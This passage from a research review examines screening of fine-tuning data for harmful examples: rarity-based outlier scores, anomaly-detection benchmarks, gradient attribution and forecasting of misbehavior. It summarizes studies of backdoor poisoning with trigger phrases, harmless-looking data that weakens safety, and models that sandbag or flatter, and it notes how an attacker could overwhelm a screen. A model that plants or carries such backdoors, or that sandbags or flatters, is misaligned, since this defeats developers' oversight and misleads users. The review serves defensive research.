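The original model scored 1.18, and a model fine-tuned on openly harmful examples scored 3.55. The harmless-looking outliers were therefore about as damaging as openly harmful data. Outliers chosen with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model also weakened six other models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. Mixing outliers into 2,000 ordinary Dolly examples at a 1% share noticeably increased harmfulness. Three content classifiers marked all 100 outliers as safe, although they flagged at least 91 of 100 openly harmful examples.

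Deleting the top of this ranking would remove some dangerous data that content filters miss, but the experiment does not show that rare examples are mostly harmful. It compares the 100 most extreme of about 14,600 Dolly examples with random ones, whereas a screen that flagged 5% would remove about 730. When Guan and colleagues trained on more of the ranking, harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then declined. They suggest that examples further down carry more information unrelated to harm.

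Such examples can also be found without relying on rarity. Guan and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that selects examples whose gradients resemble those of known harmful data and differ from those of safe data. The earlier method did about as well, scoring 3.40 on Dolly and 3.52 on Alpaca. *Follow the Gradient* reports that 100 harmless-looking examples chosen this way raised the success rate of attacks on a model above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

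Feldman and Zhang's memorization score is also a measure of self-influence, though they estimated it by retraining networks and Guan and colleagues estimated it from gradients. Feldman and Zhang found that examples with high scores help a model with rare cases, while Guan and colleagues found that they weaken its safety. Both could be true of the same dataset. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that useful rare examples and useless or mislabeled ones can both have high self-influence, so a screen can't separate them by score alone.

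### Harmless to read, harmless to train on

How an example reads and what it does in training can combine in four ways:

| | Useful or neutral in training | Damaging in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to read | A question about Faroese grammar | The highest-scoring Dolly examples |
| Unpleasant to read | A refusal that repeats a dangerous request | Instructions for a crime |

The distinction changes what counts as a false alarm. In the first table of this section, 495 of the 585 flagged conversations looked harmless. If 50 of these would damage the model's safety, the screen's precision is 24%, not 15%. A reviewer who restores the flagged conversations that look fine would put all 50 back into the training data.

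The same distinction applies to the filter audits, where researchers judged text by reading it or by who might have written it. None of them trained a model on the removed text, so they can't rule out that some of it would have done harm. But nothing in Guan and colleagues' results suggests that text in a minority dialect weakens safety. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out words associated with a group made a model worse at handling that group's language.

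Refusals are rare examples that a developer would especially want to keep. *DataRx* (2026) cites a study that sorted safety examples into four types and found that refusals of harmful instructions improved safety most. Guan and colleagues removed refusals from Dolly and Alpaca before their experiments. Adding as few as five safety examples to the fine-tuning data then reduced harmfulness. Adding more examples with explicit refusals reduced it further, but adding more with neutral answers sometimes raised it slightly.

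If a screen flags 60% of refusals and a dataset has only five, the screen will delete three of them on average. Neither paper measured how often a rarity screen flags refusals. The rate probably depends on how many refusals the dataset has, since hundreds with similar wording would form a dense cluster.

### When 250 documents are enough

Base rates matter most when only a tiny share of the data is harmful, and that can be enough for an attack to succeed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

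In their tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The larger models trained on far more clean text, so the poisoned share of training tokens fell from 0.0035% for the smallest models to 0.00016% for the largest, with no loss of effect. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

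The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the training set would contain about 155 million documents. A screen with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 225 poisoned documents and 7.7 million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 34,000 would be poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the screen could flag no more than about one clean document in 690,000.

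Nobody could review 7.7 million documents by hand, but deleting them all would leave only 25 poisoned ones, well below the 100 that were too few for the attack to work. The screen could therefore stop the attack with a precision of 0.003%, if the developer accepted losing 5% of the clean data overall and possibly much more of some groups' data. An attacker who expected this could plant 2,500 documents, and the 250 that got through would be enough.

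This calculation assumes 90% recall. Souly and colleagues did not test outlier scores. Their experiments show that harmful documents can be very few, but not that they lie in sparse regions. A filter based on training loss would probably catch long runs of random tokens, but it might easily miss a planted document written in ordinary prose.

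## What anomaly detection benchmarks show

A benchmark is a set of test datasets on which researchers compare methods under the same conditions. In anomaly detection, each dataset has labels marking some examples as anomalies. Researchers withhold these labels from unsupervised detectors and use them only to grade the detectors' rankings. With such detectors, researchers look for statistical outliers and hope that they are the anomalies. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) call this assumption "outliers-as-targets" in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*. It is close to premises 2 and 3 combined, with "anomalous" in place of "harmful".

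### Scores across many datasets

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports 98,436 experiments with 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. Most of the datasets were tables of numbers from fields such as medicine and finance, and ten consisted of representations extracted from images and text. Fourteen of the algorithms were unsupervised, seven were semi-supervised (they learned from a few labeled anomalies and a large amount of unlabeled data), and nine were ordinary supervised classifiers.

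No unsupervised method was statistically better than the others. Labels made more difference than the choice of detector. When 1% of the anomalies had labels, semi-supervised methods had a median AUROC of 0.756, and most of them beat the best unsupervised method. Supervised classifiers had a median of 0.608 with the same share of labels, and most needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to beat the best unsupervised method. In a typical text dataset from this collection, 1% of the training anomalies is three or four examples. In the running example, it would be a single flattering conversation.

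*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) updated this result with 36 algorithms, 61 datasets and over 700,000 experiments. Specialized methods led only when labels were very scarce. One of its measures was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly a screen's average precision as its threshold loosens until it has found every anomaly. Random guessing scores about the share of anomalies in the data, which is 0.05 for the text datasets. When 1% of the anomalies had labels, DevNet, a specialized method, scored 0.555 on tables, 0.459 on images and 0.272 on text. With 10% labeled, a general classifier scored higher than DevNet on tables.

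Unsupervised detection on the same data remains difficult. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* compared a new detector, WAND, with 16 others on the 47 datasets that were originally tables. Anomalies made up between 0.03% and 39.9% of each dataset. WAND had the best mean AUROC, at 0.777, followed by isolation forest at 0.762. Neighbor distance reached 0.729 and local outlier factor 0.658. The slowest methods were not run on the largest datasets, so these averages do not all cover the same data. WAND's results did not differ significantly from those of 11 of the 16 other detectors. Even using the true labels to choose one of WAND's settings for each dataset raised its mean only to 0.800.

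Precision was less impressive than these AUROCs. WAND's mean AUPR was 0.395, while random guessing would score about 0.12 on these datasets. A one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around most of the data, had a lower AUROC (0.730) than WAND but a slightly higher AUPR (0.401). Precision would be worse in the running example, where only 1% of the data is harmful. If the scores of flattering and harmless conversations followed bell curves of equal width, a screen with an AUROC of 0.777 would have to flag about 1,400 harmless conversations to catch 50 flattering ones.

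*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller, 2025) tested 20 methods on 121 datasets from the same collection and also found none significantly better than all the rest. But local outlier factor, which ranked near the bottom in the 2026 comparison, ranked near the top here, along with neighbor distance. One likely reason is that Klüttermann and colleagues trained every detector on clean data, so anomalies could not mask one another. They also used more datasets, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of clean data.

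### More anomalies and tighter clusters

Emmott and colleagues built 25,685 test datasets out of 19 real ones to find out what makes anomalies hard to detect. They varied the share of anomalies, how tightly the anomalies clustered, how closely they resembled normal points, and how much irrelevant information the data contained. They measured clustering by

log(variance of normal points / variance of anomalies)

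which is positive when the anomalies are packed more tightly than the normal points. They then ran eight detectors on every dataset and fitted a regression to the results.

Scores fell as any of the four properties increased. According to the regression, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 when 1% of the data is anomalous would drop to about 0.65 at 10%, other things being equal. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 when the anomalies and normal points have the same variance would drop to about 0.72 if the anomalies had a quarter of the normal points' variance. These are average effects, and the regression explained only half of the variation in AUROC.

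The source dataset mattered much more than the detector. Leaving the source dataset out of the regression reduced the share of variation explained by 24 percentage points, compared with 5 for the detector. Isolation forest was best overall, but Emmott and colleagues could make a different detector rank first by using only four of the 19 source datasets. A developer therefore has little reason to expect the detector that wins a benchmark to be the best one for chat transcripts.

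Sophisticated detectors also gained little over a very simple one. On 41% of the test datasets, some of them deliberately very hard, none of the eight detectors had an AUROC clearly better than random. On the rest, the researchers compared the detectors with one that scores each point by its distance from the mean. Six of the eight beat it by an average of only 6% to 11%, and the other two did worse.

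Han and colleagues tested repetition by copying the anomalies up to six times. The AUROC of unsupervised methods fell by a median of 16.43%. It fell by 0.05% for semi-supervised methods and rose by 0.13% for supervised ones. Han and colleagues explain that unsupervised methods rely on anomalies being a small minority. If 5% of a dataset is anomalous and each anomaly then appears six times, their share of the dataset rises to 24%. Copying also makes the anomalies denser, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

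The test may understate the problem for someone screening fine-tuning data. The researchers split each dataset into training and test sets before copying anything, so no test anomaly had copies of itself in the training set. A developer usually scores the same data the screen was trained on, so the copies would be one another's nearest neighbors.

The other robustness tests also favored methods with labels. When irrelevant features made up as much as half of the data, no supervised method lost more than 5% of its AUROC, while some unsupervised and semi-supervised methods lost up to 10%. A few wrong labels did little damage. With 5% of the labels wrong, semi-supervised methods lost a median of 1.52% and supervised ones 1.91%.

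### Results on text

*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested anomaly detection on six collections of text, which is closer to conversation than tables of medical measurements are. The anomalies were spam, falsehoods or abuse, reduced to about 3% to 5% of each collection. The researchers turned the texts into representations with eight language models and applied eight detectors to each model's representations, for 64 combinations. The table shows the best AUROC for each dataset and the result for neighbor distance on one of OpenAI's representations.

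| Anomalies | Best of 64 combinations | Neighbor distance, one representation |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 0.964 | 0.829 |
| COVID-19 fake news | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| SMS spam | 0.882 | 0.170 |
| False statements (LIAR2) | 0.792 | 0.769 |
| Hate speech | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| Offensive language | 0.559 | 0.550 |

The scores in the middle column are optimistic, because picking the best combination requires the labels. Despite this advantage, the score for offensive language is not clear evidence of detection. That dataset had only 21 anomalies, so a random ranking would typically score about 0.06 above or below 0.5.

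The problem with the template conversations also appears in measurements on SMS spam. Cao and colleagues found that spam messages form compact clusters, so each has close neighbors. Neighbor distance therefore ranked an ordinary message as more suspicious than a spam message 83% of the time. But the same score on the same representation performed best of all 64 combinations on COVID-19 fake news.

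Hate speech was hard to detect for a different reason. It was scattered among the normal posts. On OpenAI's three representations, 20 of the 24 combinations scored below 0.5, so the hateful posts tended to look more ordinary than the others. Cao and colleagues explain that spam has visible marks, such as links and misspelled drug names, while hate speech often depends on sarcasm, cultural references or context. Praise for a terrible investment seems closer to hate speech than to spam, because its wording is ordinary and the harm lies in what it praises.

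*Beyond a Single Perspective* (2026) reports a similar pattern on ten datasets.

*Beyond a Single Perspective* reports that local outlier factor, applied to representations from BERT, an older language model, had an AUROC of 0.93 on BBC news articles, 0.50 on movie reviews and 0.47 on hate speech. A new method that combines several representations did best on nine of the ten datasets.

Better text representations can improve anomaly detection. *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi, 2026) recasts classification tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text representations, as anomaly detection tasks. In these tests, representations from models trained to judge similarity suited detectors better, partly because of their geometry. A simple adjustment that brought representations closer to what classical detectors assume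 improved detection significantly.

### Where the anomalies come from

Researchers build most text benchmarks for anomaly detection from datasets made for other purposes. *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) explains that the field lacks dedicated datasets, so researchers add anomalies to ordinary collections. One of its examples is a legal document that mentions a football player and ends up among sports articles. Han and colleagues similarly treated one news topic as normal and removed articles on the others until those made up 5% of the data. In their collections of Amazon and IMDb reviews, the negative reviews are the anomalies.

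This procedure guarantees premise 1, that anomalies are a small minority. Han and colleagues also kept only datasets with less than 40% anomalies, and the median share was 5%. Their results therefore can't show how a detector would behave on data like the late reinforcement learning transcripts, most of which contained the same cheat.

Thinning can also help premise 2 hold. Articles about science would normally form a dense group, but after a researcher deletes most of them, the rest have fewer close neighbors and are easier to detect with a density score. Their sparseness comes partly from the deletion. Thinning doesn't always make a group sparse, though, and the SMS spam stayed tightly clustered after it.

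A more basic problem is that an article can be on another topic without teaching a model anything harmful. Suppose a researcher turned the running example into a benchmark by labeling the 500 conversations about rare diseases and Faroese grammar as the anomalies. In the concentrated case, none of those 500 is flattering, yet a detector that ranked them first would have a perfect AUROC, because the benchmark would count every failure of premise 3 as a success.

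Negative reviews are also a poor stand-in for harm, because learning from a one-star restaurant review does not make a model misaligned. Some datasets do contain naturally rare and harmful anomalies, such as one in Han and colleagues' collection with 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. But harm to a fraud victim is different from harm to a trained model, and none of these benchmarks involves training a language model on the examples to see which ones change its behavior.

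### Matching the detector to the anomaly

Benchmarks are more useful for showing when each detector works. Han and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the normal points in each dataset, then generated four types of artificial anomaly.

| Type | How the anomalies differ from normal points | Best unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same centers, but five times the variance, so they stray from their own neighborhood | Local outlier factor |
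| Global | Spread evenly over a range slightly wider than the data's | Neighbor distance |
| Dependency | Each feature looks normal, but the usual relationships between features are missing | Neighbor distance |
| Clustered | Grouped together around a center shifted far from the normal one | One-class support vector machine |

Although no method was best on the real datasets, each type of artificial anomaly had a clear best method or small group of methods. Local outlier factor was second best on dependency anomalies but did poorly on clustered ones. The result for global anomalies largely follows from how they are generated. They are drawn evenly over the whole range, which matches the contamination model's even-spread assumption, and ranking by low density is correct under that assumption.

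Knowing the type of anomaly often helped more than having labels. On local, global and dependency anomalies, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised method. Han and colleagues suggest that a few labeled examples cannot represent anomalies that differ from one another. Clustered anomalies resemble one another, so a few labels were enough for the semi-supervised methods to outperform the unsupervised ones.

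Misaligned data could belong to any of these types. Poisoned examples that share a trigger and a reply would probably be clustered anomalies. Flattery might be a dependency anomaly, because terrible plans and warm replies are both common and only their combination is unusual. Neighbor distance might then find it if the representation records both the plan's quality and the reply's warmth. Someone worried about unknown harms doesn't know which type to expect, so they can't choose a detector to match it.

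Even knowing the type of anomaly does not settle which detection method to use. For highly clustered anomalies, Emmott and colleagues recommend local outlier factor and a method that compares the angles between an example's neighbors, but Han and colleagues found that local outlier factor performed poorly on them. The settings may explain the disagreement. Emmott and colleagues compared each point with the nearest 3% of the dataset, which was often more than the entire group of anomalies, while Han and colleagues used default settings. Local outlier factor can detect a tight cluster only if the comparison includes points outside it. For the template conversations, that would take at least 100 neighbors, but the developer doesn't know how many copies there are and so can't tell how many neighbors to use.

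## Screening by a trusted reference or a known harm

A screen can use information other than rarity, such as conversations already known to be good, examples of the behavior to avoid, or the judgment of a reader who can tell what a conversation would teach. All of these take more work than a rarity screen, and each relies on its own assumption about harmful data.

### Comparison with trusted data

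One way to use a trusted reference set is to compute an outlier score against it instead of against the dataset being screened. The screened data then no longer affects what counts as normal, which removes two of the four premises. Harmful examples need not be a minority, and they cannot mask one another.

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to a model's internal activity. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in 2022. A supervisor may not understand how a model reaches its answers, but may still be able to tell that it is reaching them in an unusual way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models with a quirk that the researchers had trained into them:

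1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that each mentioned a name. With 16 names, including Alice, the model learned to answer correctly. With 16 others, including Bob, it learned to use a faulty shortcut.
2. They recorded each model's activations on a trusted set, which contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names.
3. They gave the model the hardest quarter of the questions, with new names of both kinds, and scored each by how far its activations departed from the trusted ones.
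4. They computed the AUROC for ranking Bob-like questions above Alice-like ones.

The harmless test questions were also unfamiliar, because they were harder than the trusted ones and used different names. In an earlier version with one fixed name of each kind, the detectors mostly did better, probably because they could recognize the name.

When the detectors used only the trusted set, local outlier factor had a mean AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.816 and 0.741. Scores differed greatly between tasks. The table shows the mean across detectors and the best single result.

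| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | – | – |

Llama never learned the quirk on the science questions, so there was nothing to detect. It learned the quirks for populations and sentiment, but the detectors did little better than chance on average. No detector worked on every task. Trying more of them would not have helped much, because most methods based on activations made nearly the same distinctions. For example, the results for Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

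A version of SPECTRE's score had the best mean AUROC, 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. SPECTRE has to estimate the clean covariance from contaminated data, but Johnston and colleagues could compute it directly from the trusted set. They looked for directions in which the new data varied more than the trusted data. The method needs a whole batch of new data, which someone screening a dataset before training already has.

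The detectors worked about as well when the faulty shortcut happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. On Mistral, for example, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where the shortcut's answer was right and 0.807 where it was wrong. Internal activity can therefore reveal that a model used a bad method even when the text of its answer is correct and gives no sign of it.

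This method drops the assumption that harm is rare, but it still treats the unfamiliar as suspect, and a trusted set may be incomplete. The science questions may be an example. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one, so even the properly answered test questions differed from everything in the reference. (The population questions had a similar shift, however, and detection on Mistral was good.)

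In the running example, suppose ten of the 10,000 conversations are about Faroese grammar. If the developer checks a random 500, there is a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the ten, and the screen may then flag all ten. Checking 3,000 would reduce that chance to about 3%, but the developer would have to read almost a third of the dataset. A flattering conversation that closely resembles the checked ones would still pass.

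Detection may also be harder before a model has trained on the harmful data. The quirky models had already learned to treat the two kinds of question differently, and detection was usually worse where the learned difference was smaller. A model that has not yet trained on the flattering conversations might process them much like any other friendly reply.

### Attribution to a known behavior

An attribution score starts from a specific bad behavior. Suppose b is a reply that praises a terrible investment. Let g(b) be the gradient of the model's loss on b, and g(z) the gradient of its loss on a training example z. One training step on z moves the weights by −η g(z), where η is the step size, so the loss on b changes by about

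−η g(b) · g(z)

If the dot product is positive, training on z lowers the loss on b and makes the flattering reply more likely. In a toy model with two weights and g(b) = (3, 1), a flattering conversation with gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A question about Faroese grammar with gradient (−1, 3) scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. For a given model, these scores stay the same whether the dataset contains one flattering conversation or 9,000.

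Many methods divide by the lengths of the two gradients, so that only their directions matter. An influence function adds a correction for the rest of the training data, which can resist a change to the weights more in some directions than in others:

influence = g(b)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. For a language model, it is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

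A cheaper approach uses activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, for instance by comparing replies that show the trait with replies that don't. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared four scores, two of which need no gradients:

| Score | What it estimates | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | How far the activation on the training reply points along v | 57 seconds |
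| Projection Difference | The same, minus the figure for the model's own reply to that request | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | How training on the example affects the loss on the model's worst replies | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | How training on the example affects the activation along v | 1,170 seconds |

The times don't include approximating the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues proposed Concept Influence because an influence function can depend heavily on the wording of particular replies. In one case, the fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and free speech law in passing. The influence function linked this reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, whereas Concept Influence linked it to data about criminality and conspiracy theories.

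They tested the scores on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to math problems. Half of each dataset was harmful, so a rarity screen would have had no majority of good examples to learn from. For each score, they removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained model had become.

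Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Concept Influence consistently beat the ordinary influence function, though Projection Difference was best for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B on the opinions and medical advice data. Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely on the math data, probably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil even when training on it makes a model worse.

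Vector Filter, which takes little compute, did well on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. The model's instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67, but its "evil" rating also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 on following instructions, and its evil rating was 0.8.

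Attribution can also work when harm is scarce, and a few labels can help a lot, as they did in ADBench. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed up to 97 unsafe conversations into about 41,600 ordinary ones, a share of roughly 0.2%. A content classifier flagged fewer than 200 conversations, which people checked by hand. The method then ranked the whole dataset by how closely each example's gradient matched those of the confirmed unsafe examples. This beat the best existing detectors by up to 7.5% on the area under the precision-recall curve, and retraining without the top-ranked examples made the models safer.

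Pan and colleagues used confirmed training examples as targets because the model's own unsafe replies worked poorly. Most words in a long reply are ordinary, and their gradients outweigh those of the few unsafe words.

### When a plain harmfulness rating is enough

Gradients take a lot of compute, so it matters whether they identify anything that a simple rating of the text would miss. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients with such a rating on sets of 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The rating came from WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and replies. WildGuard classed all the wrong advice as unsafe, but the probabilities it assigned still provided a ranking.

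After fine-tuning on the career advice, the language model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test prompts. The researchers then removed a fifth of the training examples in various ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

| Fifth removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Rated most harmful | No significant change |
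| Rated least harmful | About 47% |

The influence score clearly contained information that the rating didn't. But all of these examples were bad advice, so the test only compared harmful examples by how much damage they did. A developer usually needs to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, and WildGuard's rating did that almost perfectly. When half the advice was good, its AUROC was 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence score. With either method, training on only the fifth of the examples ranked safest produced no misalignment.

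Removing the worst-ranked fifth of the mixed data worked slightly better with the influence score than with WildGuard, even though WildGuard removed more of the bad advice. The amount removed limits both methods. If half of a dataset is harmful and a perfect screen deletes 20% of the dataset, 37.5% of the remaining data is still harmful (30 parts out of 80).

Paulo and colleagues also ranked the wrong advice by training loss, as some rarity screens do, but this did little or nothing to identify the influential examples. The most influential ones tended to be confident and plainly wrong, such as one telling an aspiring DevOps engineer to study only HTML and CSS. The least influential were often merely unhelpful, such as one recommending a beginner's Excel class to an experienced analyst. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that subtle errors misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than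 obvious ones, though the models and the grading were different.

Even training on only the least influential 5% of the data produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5%. Attribution works best when the damage is concentrated in a small part of the data. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced in OLMo 3 was spread too widely for attribution to help.

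The rankings also depended on the model. Scores from one model were usually less effective for filtering another model's data, and some pairs of models had negatively correlated rankings of the career and education advice.

### Harm that a reader would not notice

Gradients have a clearer advantage when the damaging examples look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe replies. This took about an hour on eight high-end processors, because the method compresses the gradients and computes them only for the model's last four blocks of layers.

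The researchers compared this score with a language model's judgment of each example's safety. They removed varying shares of the data, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the rest, and attacked the model by adding optimized strings of characters to harmful requests.

| Share removed | Attack success, language model judge | Attack success, gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
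| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The differences at 5% and 10% are within the margin of error, but the difference at 20% is not. Past 20%, both methods seem to have already removed the damaging examples and begun to remove useful ones. At 20%, filtering by the gradient score also reduced attack success from 47.7% to 37% in a Qwen model and from 48% to 41% in an OLMo model, with little loss of ability.

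It is hard to say what the removed examples had in common. In one set of math problems, the filter was more likely to remove those with Python error messages. In another, it removed word problems solved by plain arithmetic more often than ones solved by setting up equations. The researchers call these patterns only suggestive. The filter also removed about 40% of two subsets of safety training data, including some refusals, perhaps because they deal with the same subjects as the unsafe replies. A developer who wanted to keep refusals would need to exempt them from the filter.

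A harder test was to connect insecure code with the unrelated bad behavior it causes. The researchers took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples and scored each by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of harmful, non-coding answers from a model already misaligned by the insecure code. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. When they computed the gradients in the original models, before fine-tuning on the insecure code, the AUROCs fell to 0.431 and 0.552, respectively.

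A developer would therefore have had to train on the insecure code and notice the damage before using the score to identify the code as the cause. Using harmful answers from the wrong model could also reverse the ranking. With Mistral's answers as the target, the misaligned Qwen model's gradients gave an AUROC of 0.247, so the secure code looked more suspicious than the insecure code.

All these methods require someone to name the harm to look for. *Follow the Gradient* used one set of unsafe replies as its target and did not test sycophancy. A developer who used the same target might fail to remove any of the 100 flattering conversations, because the gradients that make a model praise a bad investment may not resemble those that make it help with a crime.

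### Reading the content

The remaining option is to have a language model read the data and judge what it would teach. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues forecast whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given kind of misbehavior, such as deception or sycophancy. Their forecaster combines four pieces of information:

- how often that misbehavior appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs
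- how consistently the dataset pushes toward it
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward any of 16 kinds of misbehavior
- how often the model misbehaves that way already

The second and third come from having a language model read the dataset. It samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, searches the rest, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another model scores that report for each kind of misbehavior, and a regression combines everything into a probability.

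Part of the forecaster's advantage over prompted language models (an AUROC of 0.801 against at most 0.653) came from using how common each kind of misbehavior is. Predictions based on that alone scored 0.713, but they can't help a developer choose between datasets. When compared within one kind of misbehavior at a time, they scored exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster scored 0.792.

These figures are for whole datasets. To screen individual examples, Chen and colleagues gave the forecast and its reasoning to a classifier, which read each example and dropped those that showed the predicted misbehavior. They tested this on a 1,000-row mixture that was half harmless questions and answers, a quarter flattering business advice, and a quarter coding help that showed sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

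The forecast raised one classifier's F1 score from 0.66 to 0.75, and its recall on the 250 sandbagging examples from 2% to 21%. Part of the original weakness came from a prompt that described flattery better than sandbagging, since more neutral wording raised recall to 9% without any forecast. But every version missed most of the sandbagging. A half-hearted answer looks much like an honest attempt by a weaker model, and the two are hard to tell apart without knowing what the model could have done.

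Chen and colleagues did not retrain any models on this mixture. For that they used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Guided by the forecast, the classifier removed 244 of them. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each and measured how much more often the models chose it than before training, in percentage points:

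| Model | No filtering | Forecast-guided filtering | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped all three models, but only the first improved much, and random deletion worked better than filtering for GPT-4.1. The models had little misalignment to remove. When the researchers replaced 100 of the conversations with flattering business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

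They also audited GPT-4.1 by having another model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with it, 1,500 for each version of the data. A judge rated how concerning its behavior was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data, and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance, and it disappeared in audits of only ten turns, so it is unclear whether filtering helps in open-ended conversation.

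Readers can catch only harm that they can see in the text or infer from it. A model can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers that contain nothing a reader would object to, and Clarke and colleagues found that examples that look harmless individually can teach a bad habit when combined.

### Harms nobody has named

Attribution requires a target, and someone reading the data usually needs some idea of what to look for. Chen and colleagues suggest that their forecaster might predict unknown kinds of misbehavior by estimating how strongly a dataset pushes toward misbehavior in general. They have not tested this, and the estimate is currently the highest of the scores for the 16 kinds of misbehavior they named.

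Kowal and colleagues did find planted data without naming the harm, though only in a toy model with 33 million parameters. They trained it to write simple stories and to respond with hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They then looked for internal features that had emerged during that training and ranked the training examples by how strongly they were associated with those features. The best version achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 without any information about the trigger or the hostile text. But the researchers still needed a trusted reference in place of the named harm, because they used clean data and a copy of the model from before the bad training to tell which features were new.

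An outlier score can still be useful because it needs no target, description or clean copy. Suppose a developer has removed the flattery and insecure code from a dataset, but it also contains 20 conversations in which the assistant slips an unexplained web address into its reply. A gradient score aimed at flattery isn't designed to flag them, and a reader asked about flattery may miss them. If the addresses make those conversations unusual in the representation, an outlier score could flag them for a person to review before anyone thought to look for them.
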